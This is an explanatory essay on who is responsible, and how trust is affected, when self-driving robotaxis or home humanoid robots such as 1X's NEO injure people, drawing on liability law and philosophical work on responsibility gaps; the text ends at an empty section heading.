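# Accountability and trust in domestic robots and self-driving cars

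## The machines, the companies behind them and the terms of liability

Self-driving cars and domestic robots move among people largely without a person at the controls. When one of them injures somebody or damages property, it may be hard to settle who is responsible, because several companies have usually shaped how the machine behaves and a court cannot fine the machine itself. An accountability gap exists where a machine causes harm and nobody can compel any person or company to explain it, pay for it or take punishment for it. Whether such gaps occur in practice is a separate question from whether they make people trust the machines less.

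Two invented cases show how hard it can be to assign blame when a machine injures someone. In the first, a robotaxi (a taxi driven by software) with nobody in the driver's seat turns right at a junction after dark, hits a pedestrian on the crossing and breaks her leg. In the second, a family's humanoid kitchen robot lifts a cast-iron pan off the stove and drops it on a visitor's foot while the family is in the next room. If a cab driver or a host had caused these injuries, the victims would have known at once whom to blame and whom to sue. Instead, each victim faces several parties, none of whom was driving the car or holding the pan.

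| Party | Robotaxi | Humanoid in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the vehicle or robot | A carmaker | The robot company |
| Software supplier | The developer of the driving software, sometimes the taxi firm itself | Usually the robot company |
| Operator | The robotaxi firm that runs the cars day to day | The family, or the robot company while its staff steer the robot |
| Owner | The robotaxi firm or a separate fleet company | The family, or possibly the robot company if the family only subscribes |
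| Remote assistant | A person at a distance who advises the car when it is stuck | A person who sees through the robot's cameras and can move its arms |
| Insurer | The insurer of the fleet | The insurer of the household, the robot company or both |

The number of companies filling these rows varies widely. Waymo, the robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, both develops the driving software and runs the service. In London, the ride-hailing company Uber works with Wayve, a British developer of driving software, and ActuIA contrasts this split between fleet and software with Waymo's arrangement. According to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's account of Wayve's latest funding round, participating carmakers are to supply the vehicles and Wayve the software, while Uber will own and operate the fleet. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith expects more such divisions, and told Popular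 Science that one company could develop the driving system, a second install it in a vehicle and a third buy the vehicles. The pedestrian with the broken leg would then have three companies to pursue, each with a reason to blame the other two.

A domestic robot seems to have fewer companies behind it than a robotaxi, but it involves two parties that a robotaxi does not. 1X (2026), the Norwegian-American maker of the home humanoid NEO, builds its own motors, batteries, transmissions and sensors, though the chip company Nvidia supplies the onboard computer. The first additional party is the family, amateurs who decide what the robot lifts and who stands nearby. The second is the remote helper, who can control the robot directly. The first version of NEO will rely partly on people who watch through its cameras and help with harder tasks, according to Letem světem Applem's *Humanoidní robot NEO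 vám uklidí byt, otevře dveře* (2026), and 1X wants to use the data from this work to train the robot.

The dropped pan has at least three possible explanations. The robot's software may have misjudged the grip. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, credits NEO's hands with touch sensing and force control but finds that reliable autonomy for everyday chores is still missing. A remote helper may have opened the hand too early. Or the connection may have failed mid-task. A column in Mint describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a live demonstration in Beijing in 2026 and fell on its back, where staff had to pin it down to switch it off. Each explanation points to a different person or company, and the injured visitor cannot tell which is right without the robot's records.

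### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers classify car automation on a common scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which the standards body SAE International maintains. The table below follows the plain wording in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*. The foundation has not changed its wording since 2019 and cautions that it may not match the latest SAE standard.

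| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Stay in control at all times |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Stay in control at all times |
| 3 | Controls all aspects of driving | Take over when the vehicle prompts |
| 4 | Drives itself under some conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
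| 5 | Drives itself anywhere, at any time | Nothing |

The most important line for responsibility is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, the system is driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* notes that the driver of a car using one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, must keep watching and be ready to step in. From Level 3 upwards, the system is automated driving, and nobody needs to watch the road, at least under set conditions. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 because they work only within a mapped area. Individuals cannot yet buy a fully automated car.

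If a car on BlueCruise makes the same bad turn as the robotaxi, the software is steering, but the driver has agreed to supervise it. The pedestrian can therefore start by holding the driver to account, especially one who was looking at a phone, though this may be unfair if the error came too fast for anyone to correct. The robotaxi has no supervising driver to hold to account. At Level 3, the driver must take over when the vehicle prompts, so responsibility is harder to assign for a crash in the seconds between the prompt and the takeover.

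An automation level describes what a system can do, but the law may assign responsibility on other grounds. The cars that Uber and Wayve run in London steer themselves for much of a journey. But Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the city's transport authority licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the licensed driver in the front seat remains legally responsible throughout. Domestic robots have no equally established scale. A robot like NEO may switch between its own software and a remote helper within a single chore, so a label on the box could hardly show who was in control when an accident happened.

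### Where the machines are at the end of 2026

Robotaxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States and China. Waymo served 15 American markets in early December and had passed 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). The company discloses little about its fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates for the start of September: over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, over 300 in Austin, and more than 200 each in Atlanta and Miami. The ten largest fleets in Bloomberg's estimates total at least 3,600 cars. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* mentions that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June over a software fault, which is consistent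 with that total.

California remains the centre of the business. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, its busiest month in the state, and that its cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. If an empty car hits a pedestrian, there is no passenger to say what happened. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because three of its cars had driven into a construction zone six days earlier. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued rides on city streets.

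Amazon's Zoox and Tesla run smaller American services. Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver* lists Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai as operating in several Chinese cities. These companies have also expanded to Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, in partnership with Uber or local fleet operators.

Europe is well behind. In Zagreb the Croatian company Verne runs robotaxis on Pony.ai's technology with a supervisor on board, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. London followed in early September, when Uber (2026) announced its first rides in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with Wayve's software. The approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a trial year, with a licensed private hire driver at the wheel, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service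 in London* (2026). In a demonstration two days before the launch, the person at the wheel had to take back control briefly at an intersection near Big Ben. On 15 May Britain opened a permit scheme for trials without a driver, but by early September no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage. Waymo had hoped to start a full service in London by September, but Auto Express now expects it no earlier than 2027 (*Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*). Baidu's partner Freenow is testing about 24 cars in the borough of Brent and also hopes to go driverless in 2027, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*.

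Robot vacuum cleaners are common and seldom hurt anyone. Humanoid robots are heavy and strong enough to hurt people, but they have barely reached homes. 1X's humanoid, NEO, weighs about 30 kilograms. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with a $200 deposit. 1X says that it sold out its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025. That figure counts refundable deposits, so it is a poor guide to how many people will pay the rest. In April 2026 the company was sending finished robots to its own laboratory and its internal home tests, and it planned to ship the first ones to customers later that year.

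Figures for humanoids of all kinds support the same conclusion. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 worldwide last year but that only a few thousand do any work; most of the others went to entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which quotes him, adds that Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids for warehouses, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. Zhou's numbers are one businessman's guess, though he has little reason to understate how much his industry's robots are used. As a result, most of what anyone can say about accidents with humanoids at home is inference from other products, whereas evidence about robotaxis comes from millions of real rides.

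### Blame, explanation and payment

"Responsible" can mean causing harm, being to blame, having to explain or having to pay, and one of these can apply without the others. The robot caused the injury when its hand opened and the pan fell, just as a storm causes one when it brings down a branch. Blame requires someone who could and should have acted otherwise, such as an engineer who knew that the grip sensor failed near heat and released the robot anyway. Having to explain means owing somebody an account of what went wrong. Waymo is in that position in California, where the freeway ban stands until the company shows the regulator that it has corrected the faults. Someone who did nothing wrong may still have to pay, as when a friend borrows a car and parks it badly, and the fine goes to the registered owner.

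An accountability gap can be partial. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, an insurer may promptly pay her medical bills while no one ever tells her why the car failed to stop. Philosophers disagree over whether there are cases where no one is to blame for a machine's error, even if somebody pays for the harm.

Negligence is a form of liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the other side owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. If a robotaxi firm skipped a week of sensor cleaning and a dirty sensor missed a pedestrian on a crossing, she has a good claim. If every company involved took reasonable care and the software failed anyway, she has no claim in negligence, however badly she is hurt.

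Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. The textbook example is the keeper of a tiger, who is liable for a mauling however secure the cage was, though the victim must still prove that the tiger caused the injury.

Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be in a single unit, such as a frayed tendon in one robot's hand. It may be in the design, if every robot of that model loosens its grip when it loses its connection. It may also be in the instructions, if the manual doesn't warn against hot or heavy pans. In the European Union and most American states, the victim need not prove that the maker was careless, which brings product liability close to strict liability. The victim must still prove the defect, and when the complaint is about a design, American courts in particular often ask whether the maker could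 reasonably have built the product differently. That inquiry can closely resemble one into negligence, with the added expense of experts who can read the software.

Recourse is the right of whoever has paid the victim, usually an insurer, to recover the money from the party at fault. If a fleet's insurer pays an injured pedestrian $60,000 and later finds that a faulty update from the software supplier caused the crash, it can claim the $60,000 from the supplier. Being paid before the companies settle who was at fault matters more to the pedestrian than how they finally divide the cost, because she has to deal with only one payer. Where no one has to pay first, she has to work out which company was at fault before she gets any money.

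Trust, reliance and acceptance are three attitudes that all this may or may not affect. Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something, expecting them to meet an obligation to you. A parent who lets a fourteen-year-old ride alone in a Waymo, for example, trusts the company to step in if the trip goes wrong. Reliance is depending on something because it has worked so far, with no thought of obligation, as when a household goes out and leaves the robot vacuum running. Acceptance is willingness to use, buy or share space with a machine, or to support its being allowed. It was lacking among the 73 per cent of Britons who told the pollster YouGov that they were uncomfortable with driverless cars on UK roads.

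Philosophers dispute whether people can trust a machine in this sense, since it is doubtful that a machine can owe anyone anything. Surveys rarely distinguish trust from reliance. The AAA Foundation, for instance, asked drivers how much they would "trust" each level of automation to make a crash less likely, which by these definitions is a question about reliance. A driver could answer "strongly" and still expect to have to pay for a crash alone.

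## How an error can leave no one responsible

Philosophers usually consider it fair to blame someone for a harm only if he had control over what happened, so that he could have acted otherwise, and could have foreseen the harm or at least the risk of it. A cab driver who turns into a pedestrian after dark meets both conditions, because he was steering the car and every driver knows that people use crossings at night. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, describe a driver whose wheel comes off on the road. If she drove sensibly, had the car checked regularly and had no warning of the fault, she is blameless for the damage her car does.

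Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm but holding anyone responsible would be unjust, because nobody met the conditions for responsibility. This gap concerns what people deserve, whereas the overlapping term "accountability gap" concerns what others can make them do, including pay compensation.

### How learning weakens control and foresight

The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias observes that with an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who is responsible. By specifying what the device will do in normal use, the maker hands control of it to the person who switches it on. Someone who burns down his house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

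Software that learns from data disrupts this handover. In a conventional program, somebody wrote each instruction, and a colleague could read it, find the mistake and correct it. To build a neural network, engineers give it many examples while a training procedure adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes a specific rule for pedestrians on crossings after dark. The engineers can test the network on new cases, but they cannot tell from the weights what it has learned or, more worryingly, what it has failed to learn.

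In the robotaxi crash, this affects the maker of the driving software first. Its engineers know that the car will sometimes make mistakes, and they may know roughly how often, but they could not have predicted that it would fail to detect this woman at this junction. Matthias thinks such statistics do not help to establish who is responsible. He imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting. Even if 97 per cent of such lifts ran close to their best, the executive could not tell from that figure who is responsible for his. The engineers have also lost some control. They could delete a wrong instruction, but they can correct this error only by training the network again and checking whether the error has gone and whether a new one has appeared.

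The robotaxi firm that operates the car decides when and where it drives and how its sensors are cleaned, but does not control individual turns. Its remote assistants help cars that are stuck, and this car was not stuck. The passenger, if there was one, had only entered an address. The family with a household robot has more control than a passenger, since it decides whether the robot may lift cast iron while guests are in the kitchen. But it can foresee very little because it has never seen the maker's test results.

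Matthias's hardest case is a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. It improves by trial and error, so its designer has to permit errors in advance. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power. It gallops around the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. The maker never taught it to gallop, and the parents merely switched it on. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

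Matthias's argument fits a robot that adapts to one family's kitchen better than it fits today's robotaxis. Developers of driving software generally train it centrally, test a version and then release it to the fleet, so a single car does not develop its own behavior. The person who approves each release has both control and some foresight. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, although insurers routinely pay for accidents that are nobody's fault.

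Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that they could neither predict nor prevent, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but if the aircraft really selects its own targets, he did not control whom it killed. Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be punished either, because it cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

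Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use these weapons, because a principle of just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Road traffic has no such principle, and most societies accept that some crashes are nobody's fault. His argument for excusing the officer is also weaker when applied to self-driving cars. Sparrow grants that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk when he fired. He thinks this reasoning does not extend to a weapon that chooses its own targets. But a robotaxi only chooses a path to an address that a passenger has entered, so the firm that sends it out resembles the artillery officer more than the commander of child soldiers.

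### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that a gap can arise in each for a different reason. They add that such gaps can also arise without machine learning, as in a large bureaucracy.

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on what a person intended, knew or controlled. The robotaxi crash leaves a culpability gap if someone could have avoided it in principle but no individual could reasonably have predicted or prevented it. The same is true of the dropped pan if the robot's grip failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. If a remote helper opened the hand by mistake, the helper may be to blame, so there is no gap.

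Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. A cab driver could tell the pedestrian that he was looking at his satnav, a poor excuse but one she could understand. A robotaxi engineer may be able to replay the sensor data and show that the software registered her too late, but not explain why. The company may also prefer to keep quiet because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe, developers guard their technical knowledge against competitors. The gap is more awkward at home, because the family cannot explain to its own guest why the robot let go.

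Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain and justify their actions to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have in mind agencies that use software, for example to allocate welfare benefits, where programmers and outside contractors end up making the real decisions. A licensing authority can end up in a similar position. If citizens ask why it allowed robotaxis on unlit streets, and it relied on company tests that it could neither check nor publish, it can only repeat the company's assurances. With the kitchen robot, citizens may have no comparable authority to question, because no public body licenses it to work in a particular home.

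Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, and people can fail in it without knowing they have it. For example, an engineer might notice that the robotaxi is slow to detect pedestrians at night but assume the testers will deal with it. The testers might assume the taxi firm will restrict its hours, while the firm takes the release as proof that the software is ready. With the kitchen robot, the maker might rely on a warning in the manual while the family relies on the robot to keep its distance from guests. The other three gaps appear only once someone wants an explanation or someone to blame, but a gap in active responsibility can itself cause the accident.

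### Many contributors, little blame

A similar difficulty, which political theorists call the problem of many hands, existed long before learning machines. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to find one who did enough to deserve blame for it. To show how automation adds to this problem, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose driver shares the driving with an automated system. One company built the car, another supplied the digital systems and a third the machine learning, and data came from other drivers' journeys. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver.

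Suppose an inquiry into the pedestrian's broken leg finds several causes. The training examples included few people in dark coats. The testers accepted slightly late detection at night because the delay was within the agreed limit. The carmaker had moved a camera a few centimetres to make room for a headlamp. The taxi firm cleaned the sensors on schedule, but the schedule assumed dry roads. The car would have stopped in time if any one of these had been different, yet each was within normal practice.

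Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that each person's share of blame shrinks in such cases. Large teams create sophisticated robots, no member controls the final product, and each deserves too little blame to match the gravity of the harm. But the number of people involved cannot explain this alone, since five people who together push a car off a cliff are each fully to blame. The contributors to the robotaxi crash escape full blame because none of them knew what the others had done. The company may be less innocent than its employees, because it could have required someone to put the facts together.

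The philosopher Kiener (2025) argues nearly the opposite of Danaher, that artificial intelligence produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This may describe the robotaxi case better than a gap does, since the inquiry found many people with something to explain. But that would be little comfort to the pedestrian if each of them could blame the others. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution‑Gap and Responsibility‑Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, makes this objection to the philosopher Sven Nyholm. She concedes that he may be right that automated cars do not act independently of human beings, but argues that once an inquiry has identified the key people, it often remains unclear how to divide the responsibility among them.

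Danaher reports a related difficulty that the American legal scholar Ryan Calo has described in negligence law. Many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and a learning system may do things that nobody foresaw. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less incentive they have to prevent accidents.

### Someone to punish

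Victims may want someone punished, as well as money and an explanation. Danaher claims that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, even if each is safer than a person. Robots lack the mental capacities that would make punishing them appropriate, and their makers often neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. People will therefore want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

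His evidence for the desire to punish comes largely from psychological experiments. People punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they punish more severely the more blameworthy the offender seems. Kneer and Christen consider the evidence more mixed, because other psychologists have collected a good deal of data that supports explaining punishment by its social function. Surveys and experiments are the way to find out how strongly people want to punish someone after a robotaxi crash.

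Danaher raises the objection that if no one is guilty, anyone who believes people should suffer only the punishment they deserve has nothing to regret. He replies that the frustrated desire to punish may still do damage. People may pick a scapegoat, perhaps the person nearest to the accident, and companies may encourage them to blame the robot. The public may also lose respect for the law if courts repeatedly find nobody guilty when the public is sure that someone must be.

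The desire may be satisfied, contrary to what Danaher expects. When Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's bombing case, the participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous aircraft morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. If people react the same way to robotaxis, a company that deserves blame could escape it. But people may react differently to a broken leg than to a wartime atrocity.

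Some philosophers doubt that the law should give much weight to the desire for retribution. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Kraaijeveld applies a debunking argument to this desire, one meant to weaken a moral intuition by explaining where it comes from. Danaher later became less worried about responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that they are sometimes welcome and that autonomous machines have the advantage of making some of them possible.

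### Do the replies close the gaps?

One reply is that the maker and operator of a robotaxi remain responsible for a fatal turn that nobody controlled, because they chose to put the car on the road knowing that a large fleet would sooner or later hit someone. Danaher discusses a version that borrows the military idea of command responsibility, under which senior managers would answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a gap at all, and so rejects both the pessimists who want to halt such systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap.

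The reply is convincing about who should answer for the crash, but less so about who is guilty of it. If the firm tested carefully and its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, it is hard to say what the managers should have done differently. Punishing them could be unjust. Danaher gives the example of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops committed while he was allegedly out of contact with them. Command responsibility also works better for a large company with a clear hierarchy than for a loose network of programmers who publish software for a home robot, because the network has no commander.

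Another reply is that the culpability gap exists but doesn't matter. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recount, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that society tolerates the occasional collapse of bridges and buildings even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that it could tolerate the same from robots, provided the robots reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person, with a failure rate as low as is technically feasible. The condition about each person matters for the pedestrian, because robotaxis might make the roads safer on average but more dangerous for people in dark coats. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers and regulators still dispute what it means for learning software.

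Responsibility could also fall on users as a group. Everyone who rides in a robotaxi benefits from it and helps impose a small risk on people in the street, and whose ride ends in a crash is largely luck. It would therefore be unfair to make the unlucky passenger pay for the broken leg. All passengers could fairly be made to contribute through a levy or compulsory insurance, as could owners of household robots. This is a good reason to share the cost, but it does not explain why the car failed to stop, and taking a ride is hardly a wrong that deserves blame.

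If compensation is the only aim, there are simpler ways to secure it. Danaher thinks that a public insurance fund, strict liability, or rules that make one party liable for another's acts could fill most gaps in compensation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, even suggest a limited legal personality for machines that have no identifiable owner. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that changing liability law may not settle the moral questions. The table shows how the main replies address the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify and, separately, the duty to pay.

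| Gap | Those who deploy the machine are responsible | Blameless failures are acceptable | Users share the risk | The law secures payment without fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Closed only if the release was careless | Remains, as an acceptable cost | Remains | Remains |
| Moral accountability | Partly closed: managers can explain the release, perhaps not the error | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless payment depends on disclosure |
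| Public accountability | Remains, unless the authority sees the evidence | Narrower if the authority publishes and defends a safety standard | Remains | Remains |
| Active responsibility | Narrower: managers have a reason to look for faults | Narrower if the standard is strict | Hardly affected | Narrower if accidents cost the maker money |
| Duty to pay | Closed if the law attaches payment to deployment | Remains | Closed through a levy or insurance | Closed |

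The deployment reply best addresses the four gaps because it gives identifiable people a reason to prevent accidents and a duty to account for them. It still needs a separate rule on compensation, since a manager can accept responsibility without compensating anyone.

### No one to blame, no proof, no payment

When people say that nobody is responsible for a machine's error, they may mean that no one is to blame, that no one can be proved to blame, or that no one has to pay. In the first case, everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. More investigation will only confirm this, and punishing anyone would be unjust.

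In other cases, someone is to blame but the victim cannot prove it. A tester might have seen the late detections and ignored them, with a message in the company's archive as the only evidence. In the kitchen accident, a remote helper might have opened the robot's hand, and the maker might have since deleted the recording. To the victim, these cases look the same as accidents for which no one is to blame, and the company has an interest in keeping it that way. Better records and a duty to disclose them would help in these cases, but not when no one is at fault.

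Whether someone has to pay depends on the law and on who has money. An insurer may have to pay for a crash that is no one's fault. The visitor with the injured foot may know which start-up released the faulty grip software and still get nothing, because the start-up is bankrupt and the family has no insurance that covers the robot. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and the public bears the loss. If no one has to pay for the pedestrian's broken leg, she bears the loss herself.

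## Why a missing responsible party could lower trust

If the pedestrian with the broken leg has to bear her own loss, the harm to her is plain, but it is harder to see why anyone else should then trust robotaxis less. Most people never read a liability rule, and having a well-insured owner doesn't make a car brake better on a given trip. Still, missing accountability could lower trust in four ways. People may expect to bear the loss themselves. They may doubt that anyone is trying hard to prevent errors. They may lack the evidence of safety that a maker's offer to pay would give them. Or they may want someone to answer for a wrong and find no one. Some of these affect trust in the strict sense, while others affect only reliance or acceptance.

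### Bearing the loss alone

Suppose, for illustration, that a household robot would save a buyer work worth £300 a year. She believes there is a 2 per cent chance each year that it will do £20,000 of harm, perhaps by injuring a guest who then sues her. Her expected yearly loss is £400, so she refuses the robot. If she is sure that somebody else will pay 80 per cent of the bill, her expected loss falls to £80 and she accepts. She would accept with any guaranteed cover above 25 per cent.

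The promise has made her more willing to accept the robot, but she still thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of doing serious harm. She also has to be confident of getting the money. If the law entitles her to 80 per cent but she thinks she has only a one in five chance of proving her claim, she will refuse again.

| What the owner expects (illustrative) | Expected yearly loss | Gain or loss from having the robot |
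|---|---|---|
| No compensation | £400 | −£100 |
| 80 per cent, certain | £80 | +£220 |
| 80 per cent, with one chance in five of getting it | £336 | −£36 |

Whoever pays the compensation will probably add its expected cost to the price. If the owner is right about the 2 per cent chance, that adds £320 a year and makes the robot a bad buy again. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, it adds only £16 a year, which she would gladly pay. A responsible party therefore increases acceptance most when buyers overestimate a machine's risk. In these calculations, a rare £20,000 bill also counts as no worse than a steady £400 a year. The rare bill is much worse for a family without savings, so certain compensation is worth more to them than the table suggests.

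Pedestrians, by contrast, get no £300 benefit and cannot decline the product. They can do little more than oppose the permit. Ryan (2020) observes in *In AI We Trust* that people who never hand a task to a machine are still vulnerable to it.

### A reason to prevent errors

If a robot's maker has to pay whenever the robot drops a pan, it can save money by preventing drops. Customers can find this reassuring without understanding the grip software, as long as they know that whoever pays for errors can also prevent them. If the family pays instead, the cost falls on people who cannot change the software. Drawing on legal scholars, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) report a similar mismatch in English medicine in *Before and beyond trust*, where the law seems to protect technology companies while doctors answer for defects in the AI systems they choose to use.

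Ryan thinks it would be good if liability made companies more careful, despite the objection that caution slows progress. He suspects that carmakers would bring self-driving cars to market faster, at the expense of safety, if they could blame crashes on the software's own decisions. Even with liability, though, a company has no financial reason to spend more on preventing harm than the harm would cost it.

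It is doubtful that this incentive produces trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers may keep buying there because they rely on the shopkeeper to guard against poisoners to protect his profits, but they trust him only if they also think he does not want them harmed. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but they have no reason to trust him. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Strict fines could therefore make robotaxis widely used without making people trust their makers any more.

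Kerasidou and colleagues think that reliance should come before trust. Their example is care.data, a 2013 English scheme for reusing patients' records, which failed after the public questioned whether its commercial partners were committed to the public good. Officials often cite it as an example of what happens when the public loses trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues blame the failure to take those worries seriously. For medical AI, they want enforceable rules and clear accountability, whether or not trust follows. Their argument applies well to domestic robots, whose makers also ask for access to people's private lives before they have much of a track record.

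### An offer to pay as evidence

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that two makers sell robots that look equally good in the shop. Each earns a margin of £300 per robot and is considering a promise to cover any £20,000 accident. If 0.1 per cent of a maker's robots cause such an accident while the promise runs, the promise costs it £20 a robot and leaves £280. If 5 per cent do, the promise costs £1,000 a robot and the maker loses £700 on every sale. Only the safer maker can afford the promise, so buyers can use it to identify the safer robot. Economists call such an offer a signal. Printing "safe" on the box would not help buyers in the same way, because it costs both makers the same few pence.

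The buyer can therefore learn something about the robot without testing it, but less than she might hope. A maker breaks even on the promise at a failure rate of 1.5 per cent, since 1.5 per cent of £20,000 is £300. A maker with a rate of 1.4 per cent could make the promise and still earn £20 a robot, although its machines would hurt people fourteen times as often as the safer maker's. The inference also assumes that makers know their own failure rates. With a new kind of domestic robot they may be guessing, and an overconfident maker would sincerely make the same promise. A maker that expects to go bankrupt before the claims arrive can also make it in bad faith.

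Buyers can also learn from a company's refusal to promise payment. If one robot company promises to pay and its rival will not, buyers have some reason to wonder whether the rival knows of a problem with its robot. If no company promises to pay, buyers learn little from any one refusal, which may only reflect cautious lawyers. If a law makes every maker pay, buyers can no longer use the promise to tell good makers from bad ones, but the maker with the 5 per cent rate must improve its robot, raise its price steeply or leave the market.

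### Explanation, apology and correction

A visitor whose foot is injured when a robot drops a pan may receive compensation and still refuse to stand near the robot, because she doesn't know why its hand opened. If the grip sensor failed near heat, the family can keep the robot away from the stove, but a lost connection would call for a different precaution. Without an explanation, she has reason to distrust everything the robot does.

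Alaieri and Vellino argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that people can know that a robot's decisions are trustworthy, including those of a self-driving car, only if the robot can give reasons for them. Somebody must also check that the reason the robot generates is the real one, and have the authority to change the software. The law professor Andrew Keane Woods objects in *Robophobia* that such demands set a higher standard for machines than for people. Officials refuse visas without explaining why, and people who do explain may invent their reasons afterwards. He is right about the double standard, but a court can question a cab driver who offers no explanation, and his answers, honest or not, commit him to an account that others can test.

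An apology, unlike an explanation, acknowledges that the speaker owed the victim something and failed to provide it. A robot's recorded "sorry" would not do this if the robot never owed the victim anything. The company could apologise sincerely, though its lawyers may fear that a court would treat the apology as an admission.

Machines may be easier to correct than people. Woods notes that engineers can modify an underwhelming robot in ways that nobody can modify a person. A fix after one robotaxi crash could improve every car in the fleet, while a human driver's crash mainly teaches that driver. For that to happen, someone must have a duty to look for the fault. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI* cites the British Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of sub-postmasters were prosecuted on the basis that the accounting software could not be wrong. The institute warns that if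 the public expects self-driving cars to be infallible, accidents are likely to seriously undermine trust, particularly where there are gaps in insurance and accident investigation.

Its counterexample is aviation, which people trust although they know aircraft sometimes fail. The institute credits companies that admit errors, safety standards across the industry and "no-blame" cultures in which staff can report mistakes. If that is right, whoever explains an accident need not be to blame for it. Looking for a culprit may even make an explanation harder to get, because an engineer who expects prosecution has a good reason to say nothing. A victim may therefore have to choose between a full explanation and a punishment.

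### Trusting the robot or the people behind it

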